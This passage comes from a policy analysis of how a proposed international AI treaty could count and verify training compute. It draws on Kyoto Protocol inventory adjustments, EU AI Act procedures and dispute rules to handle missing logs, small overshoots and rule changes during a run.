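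Small developers would find the paperwork harder than large companies would. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^22 FLOP takes only about 7,000 H100-hours, so sending inspectors from two countries could cost more than the training. The European Commission faced a milder version of this problem when it decided which models to regard as general-purpose. It first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP and then raised it to 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic and other non-commercial researchers, whom it did not mean to regulate.

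A treaty can't exempt university researchers entirely, because a state could run a secret project through a university. But a one-page report would be enough for most of their runs. Filing it would also help the researchers, because if a rival state later noticed a busy cluster at their university, the run would already be on record.

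## Could uncertain declarations be adjusted as greenhouse gas inventories are?

Inspectors will sometimes find gaps in the records of a declared training run. Climate negotiators faced the same problem with national greenhouse gas inventories, the yearly accounts of what each country emits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries, at first for 2008 to 2012. If a country's figures were incomplete or badly calculated, foreign experts could replace them with their own estimates, which they deliberately made unfavourable to the country.

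### How an inventory resembles a compute declaration

Countries calculate most of their emissions instead of measuring them. For each source, officials multiply activity data, such as the number of cattle, by an emission factor, such as the methane one animal produces in a year. If a country has 2 million cattle and each produces 50 kilograms, the herd emits 100,000 tonnes. Officials then add up the emissions from all sources.

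A hardware-based estimate of compute works in much the same way. The example run's activity data is its 590,000 chip-hours. The equivalent of an emission factor is the number of operations per chip-hour, about 1.43 × 10^18 at 40 per cent utilisation. Multiplying the two gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. In both cases, outsiders can check the activity data more easily than the factor, because they can count cattle or chips but not the methane or operations from each one.

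### From a question to an adjustment

Governments adopted the review rules in late 2005 under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC). A team of experts reviews each country's inventory every year. The experts serve in a personal capacity and may not be nationals of the country under review or receive its funding. According to the UNFCCC review report, the team that reviewed Slovakia's 2010 submission included experts from Chile, Thailand, Egypt, Norway and Mongolia.

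The team and the country then work through a fixed timetable:

- within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, the team sends the country a list of problems and says which ones might need an adjustment;
- the country has six weeks to respond, and may submit better estimates if the team asks for them;
- within another eight weeks, the team drafts its report and calculates adjustments for any problems that remain;
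- the country has four weeks to accept or reject the adjustments, and silence counts as acceptance;
- the team finishes its report within four more weeks.

The whole process can take 47 weeks. If the country rejects an adjustment, the matter goes to the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee, which has 12 weeks to decide.

Inventory reviewers may adjust a figure only if the data are incomplete or the country departed from the agreed methods, though they can also start the procedure if they cannot see how the country reached its figure. A country that follows the methods can therefore keep a very uncertain figure. A compute treaty could adopt the same principle. If a developer used the agreed method and kept its logs, inspectors would not adjust its declared total, even if it might be wrong by 15 per cent.

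Reviewers replace only the faulty part of a calculation. If the cattle count is sound but the methane figure is not, they keep the count. Their first choice for the replacement is a standard international formula, followed by extending the country's own figures from other years, with averages from similar countries as a last resort. But if an otherwise reliable series is missing no more than two years, they prefer to extend that series.

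According to UNFCCC (2013), yearly reviews of individual greenhouse gas inventories became mandatory in 2003, five years before the first limits applied, so countries had time to get used to them. A compute treaty could likewise begin with a trial period in which inspectors reviewed declarations but their findings had no consequences.

### How large is the adjustment?

After choosing a replacement value, reviewers multiply it by a conservativeness factor. The size of the factor depends on how uncertain that kind of figure usually is:

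| Estimated uncertainty | Factor for emissions in a year under the limit | Factor for emissions in the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

A country's limit was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. It could therefore gain by understating its current emissions or by overstating its base-year emissions, which would raise its limit. Reviewers use the factors to raise doubtful current figures and lower doubtful base-year figures.

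Suppose reviewers reject a country's figure of 50 kilograms of methane per animal and substitute a standard value of 60. For a year when the limit applies, they would multiply 60 by 1.12, the factor for methane from livestock, to get 67.2 kilograms. This would raise the emissions counted for the country's 2 million cattle from 100,000 tonnes to 134,400. For the base year, they would multiply 60 by 0.89 to get 53.4 kilograms. This is higher than the country's own figure and would increase its allowance. Because an adjustment can never help the country, the reviewers would leave the 50 in place.

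If a treaty counted only training after its start date, the training before that date would be the equivalent of the base year in greenhouse gas inventories. A developer with an unfinished model could gain by exaggerating how much of the training came before the start date, so inspectors should use a low estimate for the earlier training and a high one for the rest.

The factors come from a simple calculation. UNFCCC assumes that errors follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios) and takes the 75th percentile for years under the limit. If the error range is right, there is a three in four chance that the true figure is no higher than the adjusted one. The published factors fit the formula

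factor = (1 + uncertainty) ^ 0.344

where the uncertainty is a representative value for each class: 7, 20, 40, 75 or 150 per cent. For the middle class, 1.4 ^ 0.344 is 1.12.

Grouping uncertainties into classes is convenient, but the adjustment then jumps at each class boundary, which would matter near a compute limit. If inspectors had to replace the estimate for a whole run, and their middle value was 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the adjusted total would be 9.5 × 10^23 with an uncertainty of 30 per cent. With 31 per cent, it would be 1.01 × 10^24, which is over the limit. The formula itself gives about 9.9 × 10^23 in both cases, so a treaty would do better to use it.

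The Kyoto rules also require reviewers to publish the original estimate, the adjusted estimate and an explanation of how the adjustment is conservative. Readers can therefore see how much of the adjusted figure comes from measurement and how much from caution, which they could not do with the American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

### Losing the right to trade

The adjusted figures counted towards a country's compliance with its emission limit. Large or repeated adjustments could also cost a country its eligibility to trade emission allowances, under another decision that UNFCCC published. A country failed the reporting requirements for trading if:

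- adjustments raised its total emissions by more than 7 per cent in any one year;
- the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the period;
- reviewers adjusted the same major source, accounting for at least 2 per cent of emissions, in three successive years, unless the country had already asked for help and was receiving it.

Late or seriously incomplete inventories had the same effect. The limit on the running total prevented countries from staying just below the yearly threshold year after year. A country with adjustments of 6 per cent each year would pass for three years and fail in the fourth, when its total reached 24.

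These rules punished poor records whether or not the country had exceeded its emission limit. Romania lost its eligibility because of problems with its national system, the institutions and procedures that produce the inventory, rather than excess emissions. A review of its 2010 submission had found that the system was not working fully as it should. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol* dates the final decision to August 2011 and the reinstatement to July 2012.

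Slovakia disagreed with its reviewers over whether to adjust its 2011 submission, and its case also involved its national system. UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012) is dated 14 July, 67 days after the review report arrived. On the same day, the enforcement branch issued a separate preliminary finding on Slovakia's compliance, which UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2012) includes as an annex. The branch found that part of the national system was not working properly, but this did not affect Slovakia's eligibility, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The branch closed the matter in July 2013.

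It made sense to decide the right figure for one source separately from the quality of a country's record-keeping, because the first is a technical question and the second depends on a pattern of behaviour. A compute council that had to decide both at once might treat a developer's lost log as evidence of cheating, or excuse a badly run monitoring system because the total happened to be low.

The procedure was also slow, as the Slovak case shows. Countries had 15 months after the end of a year to prepare their inventory, according to GHG Management Institute's *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* The 2011 submission therefore covered emissions up to 2009, and the branch ruled on the adjustments two and a half years after the end of 2009. The final accounts took even longer. Kyoto's second period ended in 2020, but experts did not review Britain's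 closing report until February 2024 (UNFCCC 2024).

### Review that leaves the figures alone

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gives reviewers less power than the Kyoto Protocol did. Each country sets its own target, and the agreement describes its reporting system as "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Reviewers can tell a country that a figure looks wrong and recommend a better method, but they cannot replace the figure.

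UNFCCC's 2025 checks for mistakes in Estonia's greenhouse gas inventory included comparing its emission factors with the range that other developed countries had reported. Reviewers also track whether countries have dealt with earlier "areas of improvement". Inspectors could compare a developer's utilisation figures with those for similar clusters. A far lower figure would give them a reason to investigate, though it would not prove anything.

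The European Union is stricter with its own members, because their national emission limits are binding under EU law. Reviewers can calculate "technical corrections" in consultation with the country, and the European Commission uses the reviewed figures to judge compliance.

A compute treaty could use both approaches. For a run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, an error of a third changes nothing important, so inspectors could make recommendations and leave the declared figure alone, as under the Paris Agreement. If a plausible correction could put a run over the limit, inspectors would need the power to change the figure.

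### Filling a gap in the example run

Suppose the developer has lost the utilisation logs for six of the example run's 24 days. The chip-hours are not in dispute, and the logs for the other 18 days show 40 per cent utilisation, which gives 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP for those days. The developer says utilisation was the same on the missing days.

Under a procedure like Kyoto's, inspectors would first ask for other evidence. The developer might have checkpoints from before and after the gap, a record of how many tokens it processed, or meter readings. If these were good enough, no adjustment would be necessary. Otherwise the inspectors would have to choose a value:

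| Treatment of the six missing days | FLOP for those days | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the developer's 40% | 2.1 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Extend the 40% from the other days, with a factor of 1.06 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| Extend it with the largest Kyoto factor, 1.37 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 9.2 × 10^23 |
| Assume 60% utilisation | 3.2 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| Assume peak speed | 5.3 × 10^23 | 1.16 × 10^24 |

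The second row is the closest to Kyoto's method, because the reviewers have a reliable series with a short gap. It works well if the logs disappeared by accident, but a developer can choose which logs to lose. If the chips had run at 55 per cent on the missing days, an honest declaration would have been 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas deleting the logs would give the developer an adjusted total of 8.5 × 10^23. Using the 75th percentile allows for random error, but the logs may be missing because their figures were high.

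A country could try the same thing with an inventory, but it would usually gain less because national totals are sums of many sources. If one source makes up a tenth of emissions and reviewers underestimate it by 20 per cent, the total is only 2 per cent too low. A 20 per cent error in a training run's utilisation makes the run's compute total wrong by 20 per cent.

For this reason, assuming 60 per cent utilisation is better than applying a small factor. Erben and colleagues give 60 per cent as the top of the usual range, so it is high but defensible. The example run would remain legal, and deleting the logs would help only a developer whose real utilisation was above 60 per cent. Inspectors should not also multiply by a conservativeness factor, because the 60 per cent figure is already conservative.

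The default utilisation has to come from the upper end of the range for comparable runs, because utilisation varies so much. An average, like the one from similar countries used under Kyoto, would not work. The 608 jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied averaged 25 per cent utilisation, and multiplying that by a factor of 1.12 gives only 28 per cent, which is below the developer's own figure.

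The treaty would need to fix the default in advance, because a case could be made for other high figures. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can reach around 90 per cent. Using that for the missing days would bring the total to 1.10 × 10^24, so a rival would have reason to insist on it. The default should also depend on the type of chip and the number format, and inspectors would have to update it as software improved.

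Missing logs should have consequences of their own, and the Kyoto thresholds suggest a workable rule. With a default of 60 per cent, the six missing days raise the example run's total by 12.5 per cent, well above the Kyoto threshold of 7 per cent. The developer could lose at most about three and a half days of logs in that run without crossing the threshold. A developer who crossed it might need extra monitoring for its next run, or lose the right to rely on a safe harbour until it had fixed its record-keeping. Inspectors could impose these measures without deciding whether the loss was deliberate.

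### Adjusting the running total

Kyoto's timetable is far too slow for compute. Countries have six weeks to answer questions, which is longer than the example run's entire pre-training.

Adjusting the total while the run is still going would be better. Suppose by day ten the developer has declared 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but the logs for three of those days are missing. Inspectors could give the developer two days to find other evidence and then apply the 60 per cent default. The running total would rise to about 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, as if the chips had trained for an extra day and a half. The developer could still finish its planned 24 days, but would have less room for post-training under a cumulative limit.

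An adjustment made at this stage reduces what the developer may do next, as adjustments did for countries under Kyoto. Kyoto limited total emissions over several years, so a country whose emissions were adjusted upward in 2009 could make up the difference by cutting its real emissions in 2010 or buying allowances. But a training run is a single act, and the developer cannot offset an adjustment once the run has finished.

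Early adjustments should also be provisional. Kyoto countries could later replace an adjusted figure for a year the limit covered with a better estimate of their own, if reviewers accepted it. They could not reopen the base year once their allowance was fixed. A developer that recovered its logs on day 15 should likewise get the lost compute back.

### Trade secrets

Inventory reviewers have public methods and extensive public data. If a country's energy figures are doubtful, reviewers can check them against International Energy Agency statistics. Nothing similar exists for training runs, and many of the relevant facts are commercially valuable.

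Some inventory data are confidential too, usually because they concern individual companies. A country can mark such data as confidential and explain why, and reviewers must keep them secret even after they leave the team. But if the country withholds data that reviewers need, even on grounds of confidentiality, they assume that it did not follow the agreed methods and can therefore adjust the figure. They also record which data they could not see. If a later team gets access, it can recommend adjustments for the earlier years as well.

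Developers could have a similar choice between disclosure and a less favourable count. Suppose the example run's developer did not want to share its utilisation logs. Inspectors would count every chip-hour at 60 per cent utilisation, so the cluster could train for only 19 days before reaching the limit. At its real utilisation of 40 per cent, it would have used about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP by then. The developer would therefore lose a third of the compute it was allowed, but it would know this before it started, and inspectors would need to verify only the chip-hours and the number format.

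Adjustment should not extend to everything a developer leaves out. A high default for utilisation covers most of the computation the chips might have done, but there is no sensible default for a hidden teacher model or an undisclosed starting checkpoint, so developers would still have to reveal those.

### Can an adjusted figure prove a violation?

Under Kyoto, an adjustment could push a country over its emission limit, but the main consequence was having to make further cuts. The penalties in the MIRI draft are far harsher, so they require much stronger evidence than a figure that reviewers have deliberately set high.

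Suppose all the logs for a run are missing, and the inspectors' middle estimate is 9 × 10^23 FLOP with an uncertainty of 40 per cent. The Kyoto factor of 1.12 gives an adjusted total of 1.01 × 10^24, just over the limit. On those assumptions, there is still an almost three-in-four chance that the true total was below the limit. Treating the adjusted figure as proof of a violation would therefore mean finding against developers who had probably complied.

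A treaty should use the adjusted total to decide how much more training a developer may do and whether its records are acceptable, but a state should still need an unadjusted estimate above the enforcement tolerance to prove a violation. The developer was responsible for keeping the logs and knew the rule, which is a fair reason to refuse it approval for another run. But its responsibility for the logs doesn't make the adjusted estimate more accurate, and foreign governments deciding how to respond need to know how likely it is that the limit was broken.

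A guilty developer could exploit this by destroying all its records, since it might prefer the lesser penalty for bad records. The treaty needs to make deliberate destruction a separate, serious offence and set a point at which missing records make a run count as undeclared. Similarly, under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that left out a source worth 7 per cent of its emissions failed the reporting requirements even if nobody could say what the right figure was.

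Choosing reviewers would be harder than under the Kyoto Protocol, which had many members, so it was easy to find experts with no connection to the country under review. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would often review their main rival. Experts from other coalition members could calculate the adjustments instead, using the published defaults.

Appeals could also deadlock. Kyoto's enforcement branch needed a three-quarters majority to make a decision, and separate majorities among members from industrialised and other countries. A similar rule for the United States and China would let either government block every adjustment to its own developers' figures. To prevent this, the experts' figure should stand unless both governments agree to change it or the developer produces the missing evidence.

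## What should happen when a run ends slightly over the limit?

Suppose everyone accepts the European counting rule, agrees that rollbacks count and calculates that the example run used 1.036 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3.6 per cent over the limit. The developer could have avoided the excess easily before the run, or with slightly more difficulty during it, but all the remedies available after training are worse.

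### Agreeing the count in advance

A counting annex to the treaty, listing which computation counts and the formula for each kind, would prevent many close cases. The closest equivalent in existing law is the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, but the Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change with the technology, so providers have to judge new techniques themselves. A ban needs a stricter default, under which any computation the annex doesn't list counts in full until officials decide otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to ask about gaps in the treaty's list instead of exploiting them.

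The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves several matters, such as the exact definition of an AI chip, to future annexes, but it doesn't propose one for counting operations. The simplest solution would be to attach a counting formula to each technique on the draft's list of approved training techniques. The entry for one-bit training would determine whether the example run's total was 2.2 × 10^22 or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and no large run could use the technique until that entry existed.

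Other questions depend on the details of a particular run. Tax authorities in many countries answer such questions with advance rulings, which tell a taxpayer how the authority will treat a planned transaction. A developer could ask how inspectors would count a rollback or a purchased dataset, and get a written answer that bound both governments for that run. If officials missed the deadline, the computation would count in full. The treaty body should publish its rulings, with trade secrets removed, so that every developer can rely on them.

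A developer might get a favourable ruling by describing its plans misleadingly. The EU has a sensible safeguard for a similar situation. After the European Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model is not risky, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves wrong. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

### Who can stop a run?

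The fault in the example run raised its expected total from 9.88 × 10^23 to 1.036 × 10^24 FLOP. At that point the developer could still have stayed within the limit by ending pre-training about a day early, which would have cut 300 billion of its 7 trillion tokens, or by dropping three quarters of the planned reinforcement learning.

It is less clear who could make the developer do this. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an agency called the Coalition Technical Body supervises declared runs. It can order a pause if a model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, but the draft doesn't mention a high forecast as a reason. A state must halt any run it discovers above the limit, but by then it is too late to prevent the overrun. The draft doesn't say whether the American and Chinese inspectors can withdraw their approval once a run has started. Each government on the Executive Council,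 which oversees the agency, can veto the agency's decisions, so the United States could block a pause in an American run.

The draft's dispute procedure would be too slow to help. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If a run had reached 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP when the complaint arrived, and continued at the example run's pre-training speed, it would be at 1.04 × 10^24 by the first deadline and 1.17 × 10^24 by the second.

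An unnecessary pause does little harm, because the developer can save a checkpoint and continue from it later. Letting a run cross the limit is much harder to undo. It therefore seems reasonable to let either country's inspectors order a short pause without the agency's agreement and with no veto. Inspectors could abuse this power to delay a competitor. In a three-day pause, the example run's developer would lose about 74,000 chip-hours, an eighth of what the whole run needed. Each country should therefore get only one such pause per run and have to give its calculation in writing. Independent experts would decide whether to extend the pause.

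Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions proposals that go further by letting states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and halt training by withholding them. Finke's analysis assumes that no such system exists. In that case, the main deterrent for a great power is the damage a violation would do to its reputation.

### If the United States and China disagree

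Suppose China estimates that an American run used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the United States puts it at 8.4 × 10^23. If China isn't satisfied with the American explanation, it can take the matter to the Executive Council, whose first members would be China and the United States.

The Council in the MIRI draft acts by consensus. It can send inspectors to a suspected site at short notice, but only if both governments agree. It can also ask the Coalition Technical Body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution, which either government could veto. The draft has no arbitrator or casting vote, and it doesn't require the accused state to abstain. A proposal fails without consensus, so the Council would make no finding against the American run. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to take suitable disputes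 to the International Court of Justice, but their article on disputes doesn't mention a court.

The deadlock would not protect the United States. A separate article lets any member act alone, including by cyberattack or military strike, if it has credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence. Because the draft presumes that unauthorised runs above the limit have that aim, China could argue that its estimate was sufficient evidence. Its response would have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency it would have to try milder steps such as sanctions first. The Council would review the action, but China could block a finding against itself, just as the United States had done.

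The dispute between the two governments could therefore lead to sanctions or worse without anyone deciding how many operations the run used. Scher and colleagues allow five days for an explanation, half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and hope that their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. These deadlines will be of little use if the procedure can't produce one.

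It would be better to separate the count from the decision on penalties, which the Council would still make. Experts from other member states could calculate the total, as they would when records are missing, and their figure would stand unless both governments rejected it. A government might ignore the experts, but it would then be defying a published figure instead of disagreeing with a rival.

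According to Finke, states might reject an expert council's judgement about the risks of AI because they weigh mass unemployment against catastrophe differently, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. These differences matter less when the experts only apply an agreed formula to a set of logs. They would matter more if the experts had to decide whether a new technique should count, so it is better to settle that before anyone knows whose run it will affect.

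### Contesting a classification in the EU

To have a model above 10^25 FLOP exempted from the EU's stricter rules, a provider must show that the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk, usually because it is less capable than the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the total exceeds the threshold, so a small excess helps the provider's case, but a promise to make the model safer does not. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and hear its reply. The provider's duties continue in the meantime.

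This procedure is about risk and does not settle disputes over the count. A provider that believes its total is below 10^25 has no reason to notify the Commission. If the Commission disagrees, it can classify the model itself and fine the provider for failing to notify. Providers also report their compute to two significant figures, which would be too coarse for a ban because a total of 1.04 × 10^25 appears as 1.0 × 10^25.

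The Commission has had its stronger powers only since 2 August 2026, when it became able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of these accounts mentions a provider contesting its classification. Such a case could be confidential, but there is no public example of the Commission handling a model slightly above the threshold.

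The counting guidance also appears unchanged since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the contents it describes match the 2025 text.

A treaty should not let a developer escape a ban by showing afterwards that its model is harmless, because that would give developers a reason to exceed the limit first and defend it later. Tests of the finished model could still help officials decide what to do with it. Until they decide, the developer should not use or release the model, just as an EU provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its case.

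### Remedies for a small excess

Scher and colleagues propose penalties for violations, including giving up hardware, but their article on disputes doesn't specify what should happen to the trained weights.

The most direct remedy is to make the developer go back to a checkpoint from before the run crossed the limit. The example run crossed it a quarter of the way through its reinforcement learning, so the developer would lose about four days of work. A rollback takes away most of what the developer gained, but it depends on the developer destroying every copy of the later weights, which nobody can prove. The Coalition Technical Body could keep a secure copy of the forbidden weights and compare it with any suspicious model that appeared later.

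Officials could also deduct the excess from the limit on the developer's next run. If they deducted three times the excess, the developer in the example would face a limit of about 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP next time, losing more compute than it gained by overshooting. The deduction would not make the existing model less capable, so it is a poor remedy if that model is dangerous. It also would not affect a company with no further large runs planned.

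Treating every excess as a breach avoids arguments over which ones are minor, but it doesn't require punishing them all alike. The responses could be graded, for example:

| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer forecast an overrun and stopped in time | None |
| The developer promptly reported an excess of up to 5% | Return to an earlier checkpoint and a deduction from the next run |
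| The excess was larger, or someone else discovered it | Also closer monitoring and a six-month suspension from runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| The developer planned or concealed the excess | The full range of penalties in the MIRI draft |

The presumption that a developer was trying to build superintelligence would apply only in the last case. Officials could often identify such cases from the developer's own forecasts, which would show whether it knew the run would exceed the limit and continued anyway.

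The main reason to be lenient in the second case is that outsiders could rarely prove such an excess. With a 15 per cent measurement error, a run of 1.036 × 10^24 FLOP has only about a 3 per cent chance of producing a reading above the violation threshold of 1.33 × 10^24. If an honest report led to sanctions, most developers would be better off not reporting the excess.

The present MIRI draft leaves some room for leniency. The Council may choose the mildest response, and the Coalition Technical Body may authorise runs above the limit for activities it considers safe. The draft doesn't rule out giving this permission after the run. But a rival government could veto it, so whether officials excused a 2 per cent excess might depend on relations between the two governments at the time.

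Graded responses can also be too lenient if officials never go beyond the first step. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the Commission, promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". An open letter that Uuk describes urges EU leaders to follow the Office's questions with the full range of powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. It also calls for the capacity to check providers' claims about compute, since the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare. A treaty could make the first two or three responses automatic, so that officials would need agreement to waive a penalty rather than to impose one.

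### Repeated overshoots

A developer that exceeded the limit by 3 per cent in each of five runs could report every excess promptly and receive the mildest response each time. The treaty should therefore add up the excesses over about two years, as the Kyoto rules did with adjustments. If the total were capped at 10 per cent, the fourth run would trigger the stronger response.

Repeated overshoots are also evidence of intent. Suppose an honest developer leaves enough room that each run has a 10 per cent chance of ending over the limit. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that three or more of its five runs end over the limit is less than 1 per cent. But a faulty counting method could push every run over without any bad intent, so inspectors should check for that first. They should also total the overshoots for each state, because a government could spread them among several companies.

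### Changing the rules during a run

AI methods change quickly, so officials will need to revise the limit and the counting rules while some runs are under way. The MIRI draft lets the head of the Coalition Technical Body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of the whole Executive Council. It is unclear whether one government can veto it sooner, or whether the agency can reissue the change when it expires.

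The draft also doesn't specify whether a new threshold applies to runs that inspectors have already approved. Suppose the agency lowered the limit to 5 × 10^23 FLOP on day 20 of the example run, when the total was 7 × 10^23. If the new limit applied, the run would have to stop. If the Council then failed to approve the change, the developer could resume after 30 days, having lost more chip time than the entire run required. Despite that large loss, an emergency threshold should apply to current runs, because an earlier start doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The developer should not face a penalty for training it did before the change, and the coalition could compensate it for the delay.

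A new counting rule is different because it usually settles an ambiguity rather than responding to a new danger. The draft's emergency powers don't cover the definition of FLOP, so the change would go through the ordinary procedure, where either government can veto it. Suppose the example run used full recomputation, which its approved counting rule excluded but a new rule included. If the new rule took effect on day 15, the total would jump from 5.3 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^23, and the developer would have six days left before reaching the limit. If it took effect on day 23, the total would jump to 1.07 × 10^24, and a lawful run would immediately become illegal.

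If the counting rule changes during an approved run, the run should keep the rule under which inspectors approved it, even if the new one is more generous. Otherwise, a developer close to the limit would have a strong reason to lobby for a change before its run ended. Any later training of the same weights would follow the new rule, but officials would not recalculate the earlier total.

The EU was similarly lenient when its rules began to apply in August 2025. Providers had two weeks to notify the European Commission of models in training that were due to cross the threshold. Providers of models already on the market had two years to comply, and the Commission did not require them to retrain those models where this was impossible or disproportionately difficult.

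Changing the EU's threshold has been harder. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but it had not committed to doing so. Under a treaty, developers who expected a stricter counting rule would hurry to get runs approved before it took effect. Inspectors could limit this by giving each approval an expiry date and a maximum compute total, so that a developer could not keep an old run going for years to stay under a favourable rule.
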